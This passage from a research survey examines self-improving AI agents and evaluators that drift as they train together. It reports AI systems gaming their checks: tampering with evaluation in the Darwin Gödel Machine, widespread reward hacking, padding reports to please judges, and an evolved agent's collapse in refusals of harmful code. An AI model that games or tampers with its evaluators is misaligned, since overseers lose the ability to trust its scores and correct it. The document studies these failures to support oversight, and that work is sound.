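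A fixed judge doesn't always go stale as training changes the answers it scores, at least over one training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a fixed judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and compared its estimates with the truth on 25,600 answers from a model as it trained. The estimates were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a judge that used a more common way of reading off probabilities. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy.

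### Training the judge along with the agent

In two 2024 studies, training also changed the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model write several answers to each instruction, score them itself, and learn to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. The updated model then wrote and scored the answers in the next round. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B did better than several well-known commercial models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions. Yuan and colleagues also reported that it had become a better judge.

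In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues argued that such training soon saturates because it improves the model's answers more than its judging. They had the model judge its own judgements as well, and trained it on the results. The win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. This method is the closest match to the worked model, since the judge learns only from its own judgements. However, AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, so part of the gain could come from preferences the two judges share.

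Chu and colleagues consider self-made labels risky because such labels can reinforce a judge's biases. They train three models together: a Challenger that writes hard tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers. The Judge also learns, but from pairs of answers whose ranking doesn't depend on its scores. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks ranks above one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

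Their system beat the comparison methods by 4.2 points on average across eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and by 8.0 points across three without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods got worse after two. It also did better than a version with a frozen Judge. This is evidence that updating the evaluator can help, although the Judge started as an existing reward model.

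The labels could still cause drift. An answer assembled from several partial solutions is probably longer than one written in a single attempt. If so, the Judge can learn from these pairs to prefer longer answers, even though none of the labels came from its own scores. Training on the labels would then raise $w$ much as refitting on accepted reports does, and checks on open-ended tasks might not reveal the increase.

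Updating an evaluator within a single task also seems to help a little. In Lin, Chen and colleagues' *Verify by Doing* (2026), one agent does office tasks and another checks the results by opening files and inspecting the state of the software. Both revise their instructions between rounds, without access to the benchmark's scores. The system passed 37.0% of 600 tasks, compared with 35.4% when the checker's instructions stayed the same and 22.3% for a single attempt by the base model.

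The 1.6-point gain from revising the checker is about the size of its standard error over three runs, but it was positive in all six types of task, and a separate banking benchmark showed a gain of 2.4 points. There was little opportunity for drift because each task had only three rounds, both agents returned to their original instructions before the next task, and the task requirements never changed. The system also adopted a new checker only if a reviewer with fixed instructions preferred it.

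Iacob and colleagues' results on mathematical proofs may show that an evaluator can favour agents from its own search. Three graders scored each proof from 0 to 7, and one of them had evolved alongside the prover. With all three graders, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 and a human-designed one averaged 4.07. Without the co-evolved grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. If each grader counted equally, the co-evolved grader gave the evolved prover about 4.9 and the human-designed one about 4.1.

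The scores are based on only 20 proofs per prover, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The grader might also have been right, since it agreed with human grades more closely than the older graders did. Still, the prover's lead came entirely from the scores of the grader that had guided its development.

Sharing weights between an agent and its judge creates another problem. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained one small set of adjustable weights in a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, compare them and repair faulty ones. Over six rounds, the share of training programs that passed their tests rose from 59% to 70%, but the pass rate on a separate set of 164 problems fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. After five rounds, the model's behaviour had moved about 34 times as far from the original as that of a model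 trained only to write programs.

The reward came from running fixed tests, so the programmer drifted rather than the evaluator, although rising training scores and falling outside scores look like evaluator drift. The experiment had only one run, and the fall in outside scores amounts to about four problems. The change in behaviour is the more reliable finding, although the jointly trained model received more updates than the other one.

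### Misevolution: changes that nobody scored

An agent can improve by every measure in its loop and still get worse in other ways. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and distil its experience into written strategies. The agent had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but it refused only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%.

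The agent's evaluator may have scored solutions to software problems correctly throughout, but refusals weren't part of the score. In the worked model, refusal would be another trait with zero weight, so it could fall to any level without affecting the score. Shao and colleagues measured the change with fixed outside judges, so it isn't evidence of evaluator drift.

Their experiments on memory do involve a flawed evaluator. They wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback on them. In a typical case, customers who got refunds had left good ratings, and the agent then offered a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, chose the action with the best past ratings over the one that served the people involved.

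The ratings were fixed but measured service quality poorly, so this is exploitation. Because Shao and colleagues also designed the histories to make a shortcut attractive, the 60% measures how readily models follow such a history, not how often real agents would acquire one.

### Which habits carry over to new tasks

A learned instruction to make reports longer is worse than a single padded report because it affects every later task. If an outer loop learns a procedure in domains where $w$ is 0.80, then freezes it and moves it to a domain where an accurate evaluator gives no credit for length, each unit of the procedure's effort adds nothing to the score. A procedure that had learned to work on quality would gain 0.10 per unit.

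*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examines which lessons from a flawed judge carry over to new questions. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", mostly using other language models as judges. When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the model memorised that answer for that question, with almost no effect on other questions. On training questions, judges were 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from the model trained with them, but on new questions they were only 3 points more likely.

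Doubts about a whole category of question carried over to new questions much more strongly. The 750 training questions included twelve on capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had got right before training. It still knew the capitals, since it gave the right one 94% of the time when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

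To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else. Under a grader about as lenient as the answer key, the model refused 5% of the capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when none was. The usual measures didn't reveal this, because the model abstained about equally often overall.

A preference for one form of answer also carried over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to these questions in all eight runs. This habit transfers easily because the model can lengthen an answer without knowing anything about the question.

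This suggests that removing task-specific facts from learned improvement procedures isn't enough. Meta-TTL filters out facts such as the location of a pistol and keeps strategies that could apply to any task. A rule that raises scores from a particular kind of judge would pass that filter because it is general. Meta-TTL's experiments don't test this, because their scores came from games and task checks, where padding is unlikely to help.

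Yue and Vance trained the weights of question-answering models and tested them only on new questions in a familiar format. These studies did not measure whether an improvement procedure that has learned to please evaluators in one domain also does so in a new one.

### How much of the evidence concerns drift?

The clearest failures involve evaluators that people fixed in advance. They include the tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-praise in *Qwen-AgentWorld* and most of the false confidence that Zhou measured. Such exploitation can be common. Batjargal and Tomuro cite *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), in which the reward rose without a matching gain on held-out tests in 73.8% of attempts to optimise GPU kernels (routines that run on graphics processors) and 46.8% of attempts to optimise algorithms.

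The evaluator changes in the two 2024 studies and in the three separate studies by Chu, Lin and Iacob and their colleagues. All five report improved agents, and none demonstrates the pattern in the worked model, where repeated updates increase the weight on an irrelevant feature. The strongest hint of such drift is the grader that favoured its partner, a result based on 20 proofs. Self-caused drift is therefore well understood as a possibility, but there is little direct evidence that it happens.

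That is only mildly reassuring, because these studies set out to show that a method works, and they ran for between three and about ten rounds or limited how the evaluator could change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an agent and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. To test for this, researchers could run the same agent for many rounds with a frozen evaluator and with one that learns from its own verdicts. They would check both setups against independent measures of quality and have each version of the evaluator score the same set of old outputs.

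### Would an agent choose to change its own goals?

So far, the criteria have changed as a side effect of training or search, not because the agents chose to change them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could plan ahead and edit its own utility function, the rule by which it values outcomes. An old argument holds that it would leave the function alone, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. They found that whether the agent leaves it alone depends on how it evaluates its future.

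Let $u$ be the current utility function and $\pi$ the behaviour that follows from it. After an edit, these become $u'$ and $\pi'$. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways to value the edit, which in simplified form are:

- A hedonistic agent uses $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u']$, so it judges its future behaviour by its future goals.
- An ignorant agent uses $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$, so it overlooks the effect of the edit on its behaviour.
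- A realistic agent uses $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u]$, so it foresees its new behaviour but judges it by its present goals.

Suppose an agent currently expects to achieve 0.7 out of 1. It could switch to a utility function that gives 1 to every outcome, after which it would stop making an effort and achieve only 0.1 by its old standard:

| Agent | Value of keeping $u$ | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
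| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1.0 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 | Indifferent, so it may switch by accident |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.1 | Keeps $u$ |

Only the realistic agent reliably preserves its goals. This result assumes that the agent plans perfectly, that it correctly predicts how it would behave after the edit, and that editing the utility function affects the world only through the agent's later behaviour. Language agents meet none of these conditions exactly, and most have no explicit utility function to preserve.

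The distinction still applies to the search around them. A search that scores each new agent with the latest version of the evaluator works like the hedonistic agent, because it judges changes by criteria that those changes helped to produce. This can happen even if no agent in the search aims to change its goals. A search that scored every revision by the original criteria would work like the realistic agent. It would avoid the drift in the worked model, but it would also keep any mistake in the original criteria.

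## How can the criteria be kept sound, and what does that cost?

Researchers have built self-improving systems with fixed criteria and others whose criteria change. Most systems with changing criteria still keep some reference outside the loop, such as a set of human grades, to check whether a new criterion is better than the old one. People have to produce that reference, and it can go out of date as the agent changes.

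### The case for fixed criteria

Fixed criteria keep scores comparable. If the first agent in a run scores 0.50 on a test and the hundredth scores 0.70 on the same test, easier marking can't explain the rise. Other researchers can also inspect a fixed test for flaws and run it on their own systems.

If the agents can't edit the evaluator, they can raise their scores only through their work, which rules out the crudest forms of cheating. Zhang and colleagues kept evaluation fixed for hyperagents partly for this reason. They consider this safer and more stable for the experiments, but acknowledge that it limits how much of itself the system can modify.

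Hyperagents also learn any bias in the fixed criteria. In paper review, for example, they reproduce the prejudices behind past conference decisions and may make them worse. Progress levels off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluation signal may be responsible. They recommend refreshing evaluations periodically.

### The case for changing them

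In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to alternate between answering prompts and writing rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for judging an answer. When every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the agent has nothing to learn from. On 100 fixed prompts, the share for which this happened was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% by step 1,000. The rubric writer was still learning during this time, but on a fixed schedule that didn't depend on whether its rubrics still produced different scores.

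Early in training, a rubric can have the opposite problem and be too strict for the agent. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), such a rubric gives all the agent's answers low scores, so the agent again has little to learn from.

Some work, such as writing research papers, has no test to hold fixed, and people may not be able to say in advance what they want.

### Criteria drift in human graders

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed nine developers using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The developers graded a language model's attempts to pick out named entities, such as Nike, from tweets.

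Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer containing something other than a proper noun, but later accepted answers if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another developer had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it".

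Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would end it, because the developers changed their criteria in response to the specific outputs they saw. A new model or prompt could therefore start the process again. When the criteria change, grades given under the old ones may need revising.

Changing "all" to "most" could reflect a better understanding of the task, or it could mean that the developers lowered their standard to what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar revisions among experts and lay users, but leaves open how far these were genuine changes of mind rather than reactions to specific outputs. Human judgement is a useful reference, but it can drift too. Researchers can check for drift by mixing some old outputs in with the new ones and seeing whether people still give the old ones the same grades.

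### Systems whose criteria evolve

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write research reports with citations. Each training question has some permanent criteria, which a language model writes from documents it finds on the web. At every training step, the language model also compares the agent's latest reports and proposes new criteria. Some of these reward useful facts that the agent has just found, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score.

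The system limits the number of added criteria by keeping those on which the reports' scores differ most. But in the worked model of padded reports, length varied three times as much as quality, so this rule would have favored a criterion that measured length over one that measured quality. The permanent criteria and the retrieved documents offer some protection against this because they tie part of the score to facts about the question.

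Shao and colleagues tested the agent on benchmarks whose rubrics people had written or checked. Without the evolving criteria, its average score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. This benefit was small compared with the 11.7 points that reinforcement learning added in the main experiment. A higher training reward didn't always mean a higher benchmark score, so the reward alone would have been an unreliable measure of progress.

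Chen and colleagues' system, RACE, starts revising its criteria when too many groups of answers get high and nearly identical scores. It also checks whether the answers are alike, since the rubric isn't at fault if they are. When varied answers get similar scores, RACE stores a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring one. A new rubric is rewarded for widening the gap between their scores while keeping the higher-scoring answer ahead, according to a fixed judge model.

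This method preserves the old ranking, including its mistakes. If two answers were 0.01 apart, a new rubric gets the full reward for putting them 0.05 apart in the same order, even if that order was wrong. If they were exactly tied, an arbitrary rule decides the order. Still, the results on outside tests are reassuring. RACE did better than the strongest system with a fixed timetable on all eight tasks, and its rubrics distinguished good answers from bad ones better on two benchmarks for judges.

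Iacob and colleagues used human labels more directly. In their system, a new evaluator must beat the current one on examples with known verdicts. In one experiment, the agents wrote software for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The benchmark's tests still scored the agents, and an evolving code reviewer supplied a second score. The best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without the reviewer. These percentages are consistent with 56 held-out tasks, so the lead is probably four tasks.

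The tasks can change as well. Iacob and colleagues put an increasingly large obstacle in the path of a robot that was learning to walk, and held out jumping as a test task. All five searches produced reward functions that could make the robot jump, compared with three of five when the walking task stayed the same. People designed the sequence of obstacles, so the agents had no influence over how the criterion changed.

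*VeriEvolve* (2026), which evolves checks for agents that use tools, points out that other recent systems still validate their new evaluators against something external. In one, agents revise their own benchmark, but Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, stays fixed.

### A two-by-two check

Suppose a system changes both its agent and its criterion, and its reported score rises from 0.60 to 0.78. To find out what caused the rise, researchers can score both agents under both criteria:

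| | Old criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| New agent | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The old agent gains 0.10 from the new criterion without changing at all. The remaining 0.08 is the new agent's lead under that criterion. Under the old criterion, however, the new agent is worse by 0.02. The way the rise divides depends on which change comes first:

$$0.18 = \underbrace{0.10}_{\text{criterion}} + \underbrace{0.08}_{\text{agent}} = \underbrace{-0.02}_{\text{agent}} + \underbrace{0.20}_{\text{criterion}}$$

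The new agent may have learned to verify its sources, which the old criterion didn't measure, and may now spend less effort on the polish that the old criterion rewarded. In that case the new criterion is better. Alternatively, the agent may have learned to pad its reports, and the new criterion may reward length. Both explanations fit all four numbers, and scoring more reports under the same two criteria wouldn't show which is right. Deciding between them requires an outside reference, such as readers who don't know which agent wrote each report.

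If researchers have stored the agents' outputs, the check requires only extra scoring. Iacob and colleagues' system does half of the check during a search. When a new evaluator replaces the old one, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator and rescores stored outputs as needed. This prevents the search from comparing scores on different scales, and it explains why an unchanged agent's score can jump when the evaluator changes. But the system doesn't score new agents with the old evaluator, and in the example that score, 0.58, revealed the possible loss.

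### Hidden tests and full logs

Zhang and colleagues kept their test tasks away from both the task agent and the meta agent, and used them only for the final evaluation, so that neither agent could memorise the answers. The drawback is that some of the labelled data, including a third of the papers in paper review, can't be used for learning.

Zhang and colleagues concede that this prevents leakage but doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score. The training or validation score determines which agents have descendants, so a trick that raises it can spread long before anyone runs the hidden test. The trick also works on the hidden test if that test uses the same flawed scorer. In the worked model, the final agent would score 1.34 on hidden topics as well, because padding doesn't depend on the topic.

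A hidden test with a sound scorer would show that quality had stopped improving at 0.70, but only after the agent had learned to pad. If researchers then used the result to choose between agents, the test would become part of the search, and they would need new hidden tasks for the next evaluation.

Logs can help explain why a score rose. Zhang and colleagues recorded and published every prompt, tool call, output, code change and evaluation result. Researchers caught the tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine by reviewing code changes. But a 100-iteration run comes to 84 million tokens, or roughly 63 million words, which would take a full-time reader about two years at 250 words a minute. Much of that text is repetition, and reading only the code changes would be far quicker, but a reviewer would still struggle to keep up with the system as it ran.

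### Human grades and slower changes

Once people have graded a fixed set of examples, researchers can test a new evaluator just by running it and comparing its verdicts with the grades. Iacob and colleagues divide their search into epochs and keep the evaluator fixed during each one while challengers develop alongside it. At the end of an epoch, the best challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it agrees more closely with the known verdicts.

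If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy on the set, a replacement can be worse than the old evaluator by up to $2\eta$ even if it scores higher. With 100 examples and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a replacement that appears 2 points better could easily be worse. Iacob and colleagues reduce this risk by ranking evaluators on a cautious estimate, which favours those with more test results.

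A more serious weakness is that the graded examples may not resemble what the agent now produces. Iacob and colleagues' reviewers were chosen for their agreement with conference decisions, but some of them favoured machine-written papers. To correct this, the system rewarded later reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of machine-written papers and 32% of those in the conference dataset.

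Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody had checked. The new reviewer was also less accurate, at 80%, than the lenient one it was meant to improve on, and it was too strict with the conference papers, half of which the conferences had accepted. Correcting one bias may have introduced another, and finding out would require new human grades.

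Fresh grades take a lot of time to collect. Suppose people accept 70% of the old agent's reports and 78% of the new agent's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 470 independently sampled reports from each agent. Grading them all at ten minutes per report would take over 150 hours. Having both agents answer the same questions would reduce the number of reports needed, but few projects could run such a test for every generation. It would be more realistic to run one only before adopting a new criterion.

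Changing criteria less often also leaves any flaw in place for longer. *EvoRubrics* argues for revising rubrics at every training step, because less frequent updates can't keep up with the agent. But frequent changes make scores harder to compare and leave people less time to approve each change.

Iacob and colleagues keep the extra scoring low by spacing their checkpoints further and further apart. If each comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a search with a budget of $B$ evaluations needs at most $2B$ repeat evaluations, even if it rescores every earlier result each time. Rescoring everything after every evaluation would take a number of repeat evaluations proportional to $B^2$. Their evolved proof grader was also more accurate than the best one from a fixed-criterion search and took a third as much search to find.

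Some systems approve changes without new human grades. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes ARCO, in which the scores for individual steps must add up to the final outcome, and ECHO, which updates its critic only if following the critic's advice improves the agent. These rules take less work than collecting new grades, but they are only as reliable as the measure of the final outcome.

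### Several judges

Another safeguard is to require agreement among critics. R*, a system described in the same survey, changes its reward model only when several critics rank a pair of attempts the same way.

Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 20% of bad reports. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept a bad report only 0.8% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%, and the two extra judges add expense without catching any more bad reports. When mistakes are independent, requiring unanimity also rejects more good reports. If each judge accepts 80% of good reports, all three will accept only 51% of them. A majority vote would accept 90% of good reports and 10% of bad ones.

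Judges from different companies may still share weaknesses. In Zhou's experiment, training an agent against its own verdicts also made its wrong answers more convincing to a model from another family. At least one judge should therefore play no part in the agent's development.

An agent can become dependent on whatever developed alongside it. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) tested agents that had evolved together with a library of skills. When the skills changed, success in the worst case was 5 to 13 points below its peak, a loss of more than half the benefit of having skills. The experiment didn't involve judges, but an agent could come to depend on a particular judge in much the same way.

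### When the judge shares the agent's base model

A judge built on the agent's own base model is likely to miss some of the mistakes that the agent makes. How much this matters depends on what the judge is used for:

| Arrangement | Main cost | Effect of a shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test tasks | Labelled data that the system can't learn from | Fails if the shared judge scores the tests, but not if they have known answers |
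| Examples graded by people | People's time, again whenever outputs change | Reveals the judge's mistakes on those examples, but may miss new ones |
| Slower, separately approved changes | Delay and rescoring | Fails if the same model gives the approval |
| Several judges | An extra verdict from each judge | Fails if all the judges share the model |
| Full logs | Reading time | Weakened if the same model reads them for people |

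An agent can still improve when the model that judges it shares its base model. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had trained DR Tulu, to write the criteria and judge the reports, the agent gained 4.4 points on the outside benchmarks, compared with 5.7 with the stronger GPT models. In Zhou's experiment, however, a model that judged its own answers accepted more and more of them without any gain in accuracy.

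The difference may come from the information the judges had. DR Tulu's criteria drew on retrieved documents and on comparisons between several reports, while Zhou's model judged mathematics answers without seeing the correct ones. A judge with the same blind spots as the agent can still catch a false claim if a retrieved document contradicts it. The two experiments also differed in their tasks, models and training methods, so a direct test would keep those the same and vary only the judge's information.
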